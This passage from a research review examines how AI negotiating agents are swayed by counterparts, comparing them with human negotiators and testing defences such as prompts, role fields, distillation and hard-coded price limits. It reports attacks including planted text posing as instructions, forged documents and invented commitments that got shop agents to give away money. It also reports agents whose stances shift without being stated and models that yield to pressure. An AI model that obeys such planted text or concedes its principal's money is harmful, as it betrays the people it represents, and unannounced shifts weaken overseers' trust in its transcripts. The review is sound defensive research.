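Agents' actions changed, but not in step with their stated beliefs. GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its actions, while Claude changed its actions more often. For these two models, the choice of technique had a statistically significant effect on stated beliefs but not on actions (p = 0.98). In longer conversations, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing. An agent that still states its original position may therefore already be acting differently.

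Some of these changes would probably have happened without persuasion. After GPT-5 did its own web research on political writers, 1.7% of its stated positions on political questions changed, compared with 9.9% of its actions. The questions were different, so these figures are only a rough guide to the background rate.

The results also don't establish that the listener's values changed. A model that hears a good argument about a dilemma may change its answer because it learned something, and the change costs nobody money. The study is a reason to think that arguments about norms and empathy can affect the actions of an agent selling a piano, but it doesn't measure how much they would change the price.

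### Directions inside a model

The researchers who found a "user" direction in Qwen 3.5 9B worked with its activations, the long lists of numbers that a model produces as it processes text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used a similar approach to look for altruism in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024:

1. The model played the dictator game under pairs of prompts that differed in one word, which described the player as generous or selfish.
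2. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, identified the 2,048 features that best separated the two conditions.
3. Zhang and colleagues combined 655 of these features into a single direction.
4. They pushed the model forwards or backwards along it while it played under a neutral prompt.

Forward pushes moved gifts toward an equal split, and backward pushes moved them toward zero. The direction also worked in games that weren't used to find it. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% with a forward push and 2.8% with a backward one. Answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed, so the push wasn't simply inflating every number the model wrote.

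This is good evidence that something fairly general inside the model affects how much it gives, but "altruism" may be the wrong name. A more altruistic responder in the ultimatum game should accept lower offers, since refusing takes money from the proposer. The forward push apparently made responders demand more, which looks like a preference for equal splits. In the trust game, the push may also have changed how much the model expected to get back.

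Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for preferences and expectations separately in another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They derived one direction in its activations from the model's own altruistic behaviour and another from its expecting altruism in others. Steering the model along the first direction raised its average gift in the dictator game from 15 dollars to as much as 55 out of 100. Steering along the second had more effect on its forecasts of what others would give. The two directions overlap but aren't the same, so an experimenter could in principle record a model's activations while it reads a plea and see whether the plea changes its preferences or its expectations. Sun and Zhang found that prompts urging generosity moved the activations along the altruism direction, but they didn't test messages from a counterpart.

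They also found that what a model says and how much money it gives can change differently. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, strong pushes tripled the altruism score that a judge model gave the answers but raised the sum offered by only half. Pushes toward forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving to a partner who had betrayed it, but it sent that partner less money.

A long conversation may make such readings unreliable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal representations that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed conversations in which a model made odd claims, for example about the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, true answers about chakras fell on the false side and false ones on the true side, while answers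 to general science questions mostly stayed where they were.

When a script had the model argue both sides of a debate, the readings flipped with the role. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was playing a part, not that its knowledge had changed. They also found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. An altruism direction found before a negotiation may therefore represent something else afterwards. A seller's agent whose readings look generous may be playing a generous character while the conversation calls for one.

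### Trust learned in training

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it shows what a lasting shift looks like. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had a model write four sets of about 12,000 documents on how people use AI assistants. The sets had the same tasks and settings but differed in the users' main motive, which was to help others, exploit others, get ahead legitimately or just finish the task. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

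In a trust game where each copy started with 10 dollars and had no record of the other player's past, the copy trained on stories of helpful users expected more back and sent more to people than the copy trained on stories of exploitative users did. The next table shows how much each copy sent after seeing ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned little.

| Training documents | Sent to a person | Sent when a random device set the return |
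|---|---|---|
| Users who help others | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Users who exploit others | $0.08 | $7.19 |

The device had the same record as the person, and the other player still kept whatever the device didn't return. The copy trained on exploitative users was quite willing to send money that would mostly end up with another player, so a lower weight on other people's payoffs can't by itself explain why it refused to send money to a person. It may have distrusted people's decisions in particular, or disliked being cheated by a person.

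In another comparison, expectations explain less of the difference in how much the copies sent. After ten generous exchanges with a user of AI assistants, both copies expected to get back about $15 if they sent all $10, but the copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the other sent $3.70. Either the copies weighted the outcomes or the risk differently, or they acted on different forecasts from the ones they stated.

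These results partly depend on the model. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 3.1 32B, the copy trained on exploitative users again sent more to the device ($3.50) than to a person with the same exploitative record ($1.50). But the copy trained on helpful users sent the device $6.50, so in OLMo the more trusting copy also sent the device more.

### Changes that agents don't mention

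An agent may also change its position without saying so, which would make transcripts a poor guide to what it believes. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), by researchers at UCLA and Salesforce, simulated 4,400 social networks of 18 to 42 agents, in which one agent, or two with opposing aims, tried to persuade the others about a policy. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models.

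After each of ten rounds, the program asked every listener how much it agreed with the policy on a seven-point scale. It averaged the seven possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, and rescaled the result to a score from 0 to 1. For example, a model that puts 60% on the fifth answer and 40% on the sixth scores 0.73. With one persuader, 53.4% of GPT-4o listeners moved at least 0.10 toward the policy and ended in favour of it.

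Only 0.18% of the listeners' messages stated a reversal. That is very low, even considering that a listener only has to announce a change once. If half the listeners had changed their minds and said so in one message out of ten, the figure would be 5%.

In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) summarise this result for a business audience, saying that fewer than 0.2% of messages admitted a change while "internal probes" showed that the agents' underlying choices had shifted. The paper supports a weaker claim. Another 12.4% of messages softened the agent's position, so the change was partly visible in the messages. The probe was an extra question put to the model, so it measured neither activations nor choices.

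The simulation assigned each agent a starting position based on its place in the network and described that position in the agent's prompt. When two persuaders competed, average scores finished close to those each model gave without any context, so some of the movement may have been a return to the model's default view.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, a 2026 paper on training persuaders, reads the listening model's answers to three yes-or-no questions in a separate pass from the one that writes its reply. The questions stay outside the conversation, so they don't influence it. But "yes" always favours the persuader, so a model that tends to agree with any question would look persuaded.

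### Whether a change outlasts the conversation

"Changed preferences" is usually too strong a description of what a counterpart has been shown to do. It would be justified if a conversation made an agent give more, the extra giving depended on how much it was worth to the counterpart, and the increase persisted after any false claim was corrected and carried over to another game. Such a shift is plausible, because the personas and the pushes along a direction both changed generosity in several games, but nobody appears to have shown that a counterpart's words can cause it. Until someone does, it is safer to say that the conversation changed the agent's choices, for reasons that usually remain unknown.

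Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and didn't test whether they lasted. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) retested models' stances on controversial claims after eight unrelated questions and answers. With GPT-4.1 nano, a new stance persisted in 69% of trials after an appeal to authority and 52% without a persuasion tactic. The figures for Mistral Nemo were 44% and 33%. With Llama 3.1 8B, new stances persisted more often without a tactic (87%) than with the appeal (75%). Many of these stances were unstable to begin with, and all the retests were in the same conversation.

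The same researchers then gave agents unrelated work. Web research took 56% longer after a persuasive exchange than after a neutral one. However, agents with no earlier exchange also took longer than those given the neutral one, and the extra activity was similar whether or not the persuasion had succeeded. Agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably change their behaviour more. These results show that earlier text can affect later work, but they are weak evidence that an adopted opinion does.

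Talking to a model doesn't alter its parameters, so a new conversation with an empty context starts from the original preferences. A change can carry over only if something is saved, such as a summary, a customer record or the agent's own notes. Anthropic's shop agent relied on such notes at first, so a customer who got a false commitment into them could have affected its later dealings with everyone.

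Saved conversations could also become training data. Kumar and colleagues found that the copies' beliefs about users shifted even when only 1% of the training text was documents about exploitative users. Those documents described users and were not transcripts of bargaining, so whether a counterpart's pleas would have a similar effect is untested.

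## Comparisons with human negotiators

People also give away more than they intended in negotiations, so an agent's concessions mean little without a human baseline. Psychologists and economists have measured how much anger, promises, small requests and sad stories influence people, and a few researchers have given people and models the same task.

### Anger

Van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, had 128 students in Amsterdam sell mobile phones to a buyer they thought was another student. The buyer was actually a program that made everyone the same offers for six rounds. Sellers could earn up to 760 points from the price, the warranty and the service contract. After three of the rounds, each seller saw a note in which the buyer named its next offer. Some notes added a complaint such as "this offer makes me really angry", some expressed happiness, and some mentioned no feelings.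 The journal version, written with De Dreu and Manstead, is *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004).

Between the first round and the last, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points when the buyer was angry, 173 when the notes were neutral and 122 when the buyer was happy. The 88-point difference between angry and happy buyers was worth about 9 dollars on a phone priced between 110 and 150 dollars.

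Sellers facing an angry buyer reported more anger themselves but still conceded more. Van Kleef's explanation is that they took the anger as a sign that the buyer was close to its limit. In a second experiment, 103 students faced buyers who conceded at different speeds. The students guessed the buyer's limit on a scale from 1 to 15, where a higher number means a tougher buyer.

| Buyer's own concessions | Guessed limit: angry / happy buyer | Points the seller conceded: angry / happy buyer |
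|---|---|---|
| Small | 9.0 / 7.2 | 240 / 73 |
| Moderate | 8.4 / 8.1 | 219 / 146 |
| Large | 7.5 / 7.4 | 208 / 166 |

The buyer's anger more than tripled the sellers' concessions when the buyer was conceding little, and the sellers' guesses about the buyer's limit accounted for part of that effect. When the buyer conceded a lot, its mood made no statistically detectable difference. Anger therefore seems to have worked at least partly by changing the sellers' beliefs, without making them care more about the buyer.

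Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) call the findings from experiments on people ambiguous, since some researchers found that negotiators cooperated more with happy counterparts than with angry ones. The effect of anger seems to depend partly on whether it is about the offer or about the person who made it.

Agents seem to respond to anger in the same direction as human negotiators. Luca and colleagues reported bigger price cuts for angry buyers than for happy ones, and the angry buyers in the *EvoEmo* experiments often got better prices. But those buyers were models that chose their own offers, so a seller may have been responding to a lower bid rather than to the anger. Van Kleef's design avoids this problem because the buyer is a script, which would also make it easy to copy with an agent as the seller.

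### Promises

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effects from experiments on people and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 and written messages by only 0.46. *Institutions and cooperation*, a later and much larger meta-analysis with 229,528 participants, also found that communication was among the strongest aids to cooperation, alongside rewards and punishments.

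Agents write to each other, so the human effect size to compare is the one for written communication, 0.46. For a yes-or-no choice, that roughly equals a rise from 50% to 70%, close to the 18 to 23 percentage points that Lorè and colleagues found among small open models. The causes may differ, though, because irrelevant text also had some effect on how often those models changed their moves.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises in a one-shot trust game. If the first player stays out, both players get 5 dollars. If she comes in, the second player either takes 14 dollars and leaves her nothing, or takes 10 and gives her a five-in-six chance of 12 dollars. In some sessions, the second player could send her a written message beforehand.

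| | No messages | Second player could write |
|---|---|---|
| First player came in | 56% | 74% |
| Second player accepted 10 | 44% | 67% |
| Both | 20% | 50% |

When staying out was worth 7 dollars to each player, messages raised the first two rates by 24 percentage points each. Across both versions, 79% of first players came in after a promise, compared with 37% after any other message or none. Of the second players, 79% of those who promised accepted 10 dollars, compared with 33% of the others. Second players chose whether to promise, so some of this gap reflects differences between those who promised and those who didn't.

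In another set of sessions, the first player wrote to the second, which is the nearest human equivalent of a counterpart pleading with an agent that holds the money. The messages didn't work, as 39% of the second players accepted 10, compared with 44% without messages. People in this game did behave better after making a promise themselves.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt. Suppose the second player believes the first expects him to accept 10 dollars with probability τ, and let γ be his sensitivity to guilt. Taking the 14 dollars is then worth 14 − 10γτ to him, so he prefers the 10 when γ is above 0.4/τ. Allowing messages raised the average τ from 0.46 to 0.64, which lowers the threshold for γ from 0.87 to 0.63. The Fehr-Schmidt formula can't explain the change, because the payoffs are the same with or without messages.

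Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, disputes the mechanism and presents evidence that people like to keep promises for their own sake. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what, so a wish to look good to them doesn't explain the effect.

A counterpart could exploit either motive by persuading an agent that it has already promised something. The Anthropic employee who took $200 from the office shop did this by inventing a commitment. Nobody seems to have tested whether a promise an agent actually made binds it the way promises bind people.

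Humans and language models have responded differently to restricted messages. In Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), *Broken Promises*, second players in a trust game who could send only a ready-made promise behaved much as they did without messages. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, a single word was enough to increase cooperation among language models. But the second player in a trust game can gain by lying, whereas a player in a stag hunt has no reason to lie if the others believe the message. The difference in results may therefore be due more to the games than to the players.

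### Small requests, flattery and named victims

The classic evidence for the foot-in-the-door effect is a 1966 study by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, who asked California householders to let a team of men spend two hours cataloguing the products in their homes. About 22% agreed when this was the first contact, compared with about 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier. Later reviews found a smaller and less reliable average effect.

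Freedman and Fraser assigned the small request at random, but the fundraising tournaments did not randomly assign small first gifts. The smaller totals that followed those gifts are therefore only weak evidence that agents differ from people.

Flattery can't be compared directly between human and agent negotiators, because none of the experiments cited here isolates the effect of compliments. Experiments on humans have mostly tested warmth, which doesn't clearly help the negotiator who shows it. Martha Jeong and three co-authors reported in 2019 that buyers who wrote in a tough, firm style got better prices than buyers who wrote warmly, with the first offers held constant. In Van Kleef's work, sellers formed a much better impression of the happy buyer than of the angry one, but conceded least to the happy one. Among agents, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm negotiators got less value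 from the deals they closed but closed more deals.

The evidence on named victims is clearer. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, described how donors concentrate money on a single victim when spreading it would help more people. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, naming a victim explained 0.0% of the variation in their results, with an interval up to 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) closely replicated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans and also failed to find the effect. In the October fundraising tournament, the choice between one person and a group explained 0.11% of the variation in what holders gave, with an interval up to 0.7%. The tactic seems to have little effect on either people or agents.

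### The same task for people and models

Most direct comparisons test the model as the persuader. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled these comparisons and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and people (a standardised difference of 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09), though results varied a lot between studies. The meta-analysis did not measure how easily models are persuaded.

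Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, collected ratings from 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants to study why people find a statement truer when they have seen it before. They concluded that models could potentially stand in for people in research on influence.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, give reason to doubt that language models are persuaded by the same arguments as people. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong on 41 to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing.

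Four models erred towards accepting replies, three towards rejecting them, and one was balanced. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed on the real person, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of those that had succeeded. So it makes little sense to ask whether models in general are easier to persuade than people.

The kind of appeal made some difference:

| Appeal in the reply | Number of replies | People persuaded | Models persuaded, on average |
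|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | About 60 | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | About a dozen | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Emotion and credibility | Fewer than 100 | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Emotion, credibility and argument | About 900 | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. The second claim has better support, since the last row is based on about 900 replies and the first row on about 60. It also fits the incident at the Wall Street Journal, where forged board papers persuaded a shop agent. Friendly, inclusive language ("we", "our") made replies less persuasive to models and had no reliable effect on people.

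ChangeMyView posters ask for counterarguments and lose nothing by agreeing, whereas the models were playing a stranger. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compares people with GPT-4, Claude and Bard in the trust game, where money is at stake. People and models both sent about half their points in a one-shot game. As the second player, the models returned 23 to 32%, and people returned 17%. Those models are old and the game involved no persuasion, but the results suggest that the models started out more generous than people, before any conversation.

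### Someone else's money

Agents and hired human negotiators both give away their principal's money, which might make them careless, so this can't by itself distinguish agents from people. Human negotiators also have something of their own to lose, such as a commission, a reputation or a job. An agent has only the substitute its developer writes into the instructions, like the points system in the hotel bookings.

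Even people without such a stake don't always act selfishly. Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game models a principal who pays someone for effort she can't observe, and 44% of second players made the effort with no messages and no penalty for shirking.

A model might even be firmer when the decision isn't its own. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster would change their mind, all eight were more resistant to persuasion than when they played the poster. However, predicting someone's opinion is a different task from protecting their budget. The direct test is to change one line of the prompt to say whether the money belongs to the agent or its principal. The fundraising tournaments can't show whether ownership matters, because they gave every holder its own imaginary winnings.

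### Differences that make agents easier to sway

Developers train models to be agreeable, which is consistent with both the higher returns in the trust game and the way models give in to pressure. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measured how often eight models adopted an answer that a user kept pushing over three turns. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, emotional wording in 13.2% and fallacious arguments in 12.9%. The models were responding to the pressure itself, since neither emotional wording nor fallacious arguments worked better than repetition.

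Most conversations ended without the model giving in, and recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas far more than earlier ones did. Training models to be agreeable probably makes some agents softer in open conversation, but it doesn't make all of them softer than people. Some concessions were also temporary. When the user's mood shifted during the conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna had dropped its concession by the last turn in 56.5% of the cases where it had made one. Dropping it would not help in a negotiation where the counterpart had already accepted.

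A clearer weakness is that a model receives its instructions and the counterpart's messages as the same kind of text. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* compared each tactic with a cooperative counterpart in the same situation. Text posing as an instruction raised the rate at which agents broke their principal's terms by 16 points. Urgency raised it by 1 point and appeals to authority by 0, and neither effect was detectable. People also obey forged orders, but an employee can usually tell when a message claiming to be from the boss came from the other side.

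Planted instructions lowered the benchmark's measure of success for the principal by 12 points. A counterpart's refusal to move lowered it by 9 points, and a very low offer lowered it by 7, so an agent that ignored every planted instruction would still do worse against a stubborn counterpart.

A person who has been cheated can remember it and tell colleagues, but many agents keep no memory between conversations, so they can't know that a customer lied last week or refuse to deal with him again. In theory this makes promises to them less credible, because a liar expects no punishment.

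A record of a person's earlier moves may not be enough to keep a model from being misled by what the person says. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, analysed games in which 42 people played a repeated dilemma against GPT-4o agents and could talk before each move. People broke their word 27.6% of the times they said they would cooperate. Eight open models then predicted the people's moves from the record of earlier moves, the conversation, or both. Adding the conversation to the record didn't improve accuracy overall. It raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when people kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

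The models overreacted most when someone announced a move they hadn't yet made in that game. The predicted chance of that move rose from 13% to 69%, but people made it only 40% of the time. This doesn't measure concessions, because the models were forecasting, not bargaining. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which human observers also overestimated how often people keep promises.

A human negotiator can practise on a colleague, but a counterpart who runs the same model as the agent can practise on something very close to the agent itself. The profit search of Wang and colleagues shows how much that can earn. The copy is exact only if the counterpart also knows the principal's instructions, and the model's behaviour varies from one run to the next, as it did in the tournament of Sadab and colleagues. This variation makes practice less reliable, but it helps a counterpart who can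 start again with an agent that has forgotten the last attempt, because an approach that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

### Differences that make agents easier to protect

People may settle because a long negotiation has tired them out. Agents don't seem to wear down like that, at least in short conversations. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, 84.0% of the answers that models had adopted by the end first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. If agents wore down gradually, many fundraising games would also end with the holder having given away most of the money but not all of it. In the October tournament, 47% of holders gave nothing, 11% gave everything, and only 3% gave more than half but not all.

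Repeated pushes may still succeed in a long conversation. By the third push, a model that had held out gave in about 1% of the time. If that rate continued, which nobody has shown, 140 pushes would succeed against about three quarters of models. Katherine Long sent more than 140 messages before the newspaper's shop agent declared its giveaway. A counterpart that is itself a program doesn't tire either, so the principal benefits from an agent's stamina only if the agent can also end the conversation.

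A developer can also make every copy of an agent firmer at once, whereas a company has to train its salespeople one by one. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, training changed small models' opening positions and their willingness to hold them under pressure. In one negotiation task, the share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%. Some agents became too firm and repeated nearly the same offer until the counterpart walked away.

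The strongest advantage of agents is that they can be tested thousands of times, starting afresh each time. Van Kleef could use each of his students only once, because a person who has seen the trick is no longer the same subject. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough for the same entry to win at least 95% of simulated repeats of their competition.

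A stable average can hide a rare failure, though. If one conversation in 1,000 leads an agent to give away the goods, 200 tests have only an 18% chance of revealing the problem, and an agent that handles 50,000 customers will do it about 50 times. A salesperson with a similar weakness works in only one shop, and a customer who discovers it can't exploit it with the rest of the sales force.

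## Controlled tests of defences

A developer who finds a weakness in one copy of an agent can fix it in every copy, and the easiest fix is to add a few lines to the prompt.

### Instructions in the prompt

Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote three versions of the hotel customer's instructions. The shortest described the agent only as a customer's agent booking a hotel room. The next told it to act like someone who needs a room and wants the best value within its limits. The longest added that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. Stronger wording reduced role loss a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost its role in most conversations with every version. The longest version adds only a sentence, so there is little reason to leave it out. Repeating the agent's role every few turns worked less well, because the conversations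 became disordered.

A prompt can also tell an agent how to read the other side's messages. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another to change its answer to a multiple-choice question. Their defensive prompt told the listening model to identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements, explain why these should not affect its reasoning, and then decide from the facts and its own knowledge. With this prompt, several of the listening models adopted the persuader's answer less often.

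Such a prompt has much to correct, because the listeners responded to features unrelated to argument. One persuader convinced 46.3% of listeners with its message alone and 65.8% when it also sent its reasoning. Meaningless padding of the same length as the reasoning worked almost as well (62.3%), and repeating the conclusion worked better (70.9%). The rate was 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding and 67.8% with 1,000, so capping the length of a counterpart's messages might also help.

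The main drawback of the defensive prompt is that it can suppress useful changes of mind. For example, a seller's agent that relied on its own knowledge would dismiss a true report of a cracked soundboard because it has never seen the piano. Zhao and colleagues' test could not detect this drawback because, on factual questions, they counted only cases in which the listener's original answer was right, so ignoring the persuader was always correct. They acknowledge the drawback and note that a persuader who adapts may get around the prompt.

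Wang and colleagues drew their instructions from attacks that had worked:

1. They collected games in which the optimised opponent had left the target worse off than no deal. For the auction, they took games in which the opponent earned at least 25.
2. The target model read these transcripts and summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules.
3. They put the rules in front of the target's original prompt, and it played the same opponent again.

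| Target | Average profit in the ultimatum game, before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |

Every average became positive, but all remained well below the 20 or so that these models earned against an ordinary opponent. The gap could come from poor deals or from failing to reach a deal. An average of 7 might mean that GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 37 out of 100 in nearly every game, or that it accepted 40 in 14 games and reached no deal in the other six.

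The two players' profits add up to 40 when they make a deal and to zero otherwise, so the total shows how often they made one. Before the rules were introduced, the opponent earned 39.1 on average against GPT-5.2, which lost 13.1. The total of 26 implies a deal in 13 games out of 20. GPT-5.2 therefore walked away from about a third of its games and lost about 20 per deal, while the other five models accepted a deal every time. Wang and colleagues don't report the opponent's profit with the rules in place, so the same calculation can't show how many deals the rules prevented.

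The rules were also tested against the same opponent whose attacks they described. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary results with newly optimised opponents, in which the rules still worked in most settings. In a minority of cases, the target needed further rounds of attack and repair.

### A reply format that states the role

Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced role loss much more by having the agent fill in two fields instead of writing free text. The "role" field holds a short description of who the agent is, and the "message" field holds its full reply. For example, a hotel customer's agent might write "agent booking a room for a guest" in the first and "That is over our budget" in the second. The program sends only the message to the hotel.

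This format may work better than a stronger instruction because the agent states its role just before each reply, while its original instructions move further back as the conversation grows.

With the format, customers' agents lost their role in 9% of conversations, averaged over hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. The average covers only OpenAI's models and Claude Sonnet, because the Gemini 2.5 models could not combine tools with the format. It is therefore not comparable with the study's worst rate, about 70%, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely lost their role even without the format. If the automated judge made the same errors here as in the sample that people checked, the true average would be about 12%.

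The format adds only a few words to each reply, but it doesn't check the agent's decisions. An agent could correctly describe itself as the guest's agent and still accept a room at 160 dollars. Shekkizhar and colleagues counted how often agents lost their role, but did not report whether guests got better deals.

### Training an agent to refuse

Training changes the model itself, so the defence takes up no room in the prompt. Sadab and colleagues used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger one. They trained Qwen3-4B on 842 replies that Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast had written as the player holding the money in fundraising games where the requester got nothing. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave away 94.8% of its money, usually all of it within two or three turns. Afterwards it gave away 1.0% and kept everything in 98% of games. They tested it against only two requesters, and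 the result comes from a single training run.

Other training can remove a model's tendency to refuse. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues in which the assistant almost never declines a request. A company might use similar material to build a sales assistant. This is the model whose giving in the fundraising tournament rose from 12% of its money to 84%. The change appeared from the first turn, when the model gave something 14% of the time before this training and 71% afterwards.

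A standard safety test would have missed the change because it checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, and nothing this model agreed to was forbidden. A company that builds its buying and selling agents from one fine-tuned model could weaken the buyer without noticing. Sadab and colleagues didn't train a comparison copy on dialogues that include refusals, so either the missing refusals or the persuasive material could have caused the change.

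The distilled holder refused every request for ten turns, which is the best possible result in a game about giving. A seller's agent with the same habit would never make a sale. In the ultimatum game, an agent that always refused would earn nothing, which is better than losing 25 to an optimised opponent but worse than earning 20 from an ordinary one.

Training on prices can cause a milder version of this problem. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a buyer with a penalty for exceeding its budget. The untrained model sometimes offered more than its limit to force a deal, but it stopped within the first few rounds of training. The buyer also learned to open so low that sellers consistently walked away, and it moderated its opening offers only later. A developer who checked only for budget violations could have stopped training too early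 and deployed a buyer that almost never made a deal.

### Training an agent to change its mind at the right time

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models in both directions. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the program generated several alternative replies, using prompts that called for different styles of argument or for more or less resistance. It then continued the conversation from each reply and scored the reply as follows:

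score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right (0 if not) + the scores of all the replies that follow directly from it

When one model makes a false claim, the other might reply "I disagree" or "You're right." "I disagree" names no answer, so it gets no points itself, but it scores 2 if it leads to two final replies with the right answer. "You're right" scores 0 if both of its continuations repeat the false claim. Training then favours disagreement. When the claim is true, training favours accepting it, because that leads to more right answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used equal numbers of examples with true and false claims, and also trained comparison models on only one kind.

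| Training of Llama 3.1 70B | Adopted false claims | Right answers before being asked "Are you sure?" | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist did best at rejecting false claims, but it got fewer than half of the trivia questions right before anyone challenged it. That figure varied greatly between its three training runs. The model trained both ways rejected nearly as many false claims and kept its accuracy. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also used a test in which half of the challenges were correct. Across three models, balanced training raised the average score from 48.9% to 63.9%.

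These models learned to switch when the other answer seemed more probable than their own. That works for trivia, where a model often has some idea of the truth. It is less reliable in a negotiation, because an agent can't use general knowledge to determine whether a particular piano has a cracked soundboard, and a liar will choose a plausible defect. These tests also had no money at stake, so we don't yet know whether balanced training would help an agent that bargains.

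### Limits in code

Code outside the model can block a bad deal whatever the model decides, as long as the agent puts its move in a form that a program can read. In *TERMS-Bench*, for example, the agent returns its decision separately from its message to the counterpart. The benchmark gives its rule against overpaying as an instruction, but a program could check the same rule before a move takes effect and send a blocked move back to the agent so that the negotiation continues.

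In Wang and colleagues' ultimatum game, the most successful optimised opponent kept 95 of the 100 being split, for a profit of 65. A program that rejected any share below the target's cost of 30 would limit the opponent to 70, for a profit of 40, and keep the target from making a loss. Similar limits would work in two of the other three games.

| Game | Limit in code | Opponent's highest average profit without the limit | Most it could earn with the limit |
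|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Accept no share below 30 | 65 | 40 |
| Trade | Sell for no less than 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Joint project | Contribute no more than 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Auction | Bid no more than 30 | 29 | Nearly 30 |

The limit does not help in the auction, where the opponents won by persuading targets to bid too little. In the other games, it still allows the opponent to take the whole 40 rather than an equal share, and an optimised opponent would probably get close by using all its tactics to push for the lowest offer that the program allows.

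The developer could guarantee the target some profit by setting the limit at 40, but that would block some good deals. Suppose the counterpart's cost is 65 instead of 30. A deal then creates a surplus of only 5, and the target can get at most 35 out of 100. Both sides would gain from a split that gives the target 33 and the counterpart 67, but the program would reject it.

A limit also protects only the terms it checks. A program that compares 1,600 with 1,900 would reject the piano buyer's offer despite the argument about delivery. But it would not stop a buyer who paid the full 1,900 and talked the agent into free delivery. In Anthropic's office shop, refunds and store credits rose as discounts fell, so a limit on discounts alone would have missed them.

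Some developers take pricing away from the model. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a program sets a freight broker's prices, and a language model only words the messages. This arrangement performed about as well as a 20-billion-parameter model that chose its own prices. That model's prompt deliberately left out any rule against going back on earlier offers, and it did so 2.64 times per negotiation on average, while the program never did.

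The pricing program never processes the carrier's messages, so neither a hardship story nor a planted command can move the price directly. If a carrier truthfully points out that the cargo needs a refrigerated lorry, the price won't change either, unless the developer has given the program some other way to learn this. The language model could also misread an offer when it turns a message into a number. The carriers in the test were simulated and had not practised against the broker.

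### Contracts and mediators

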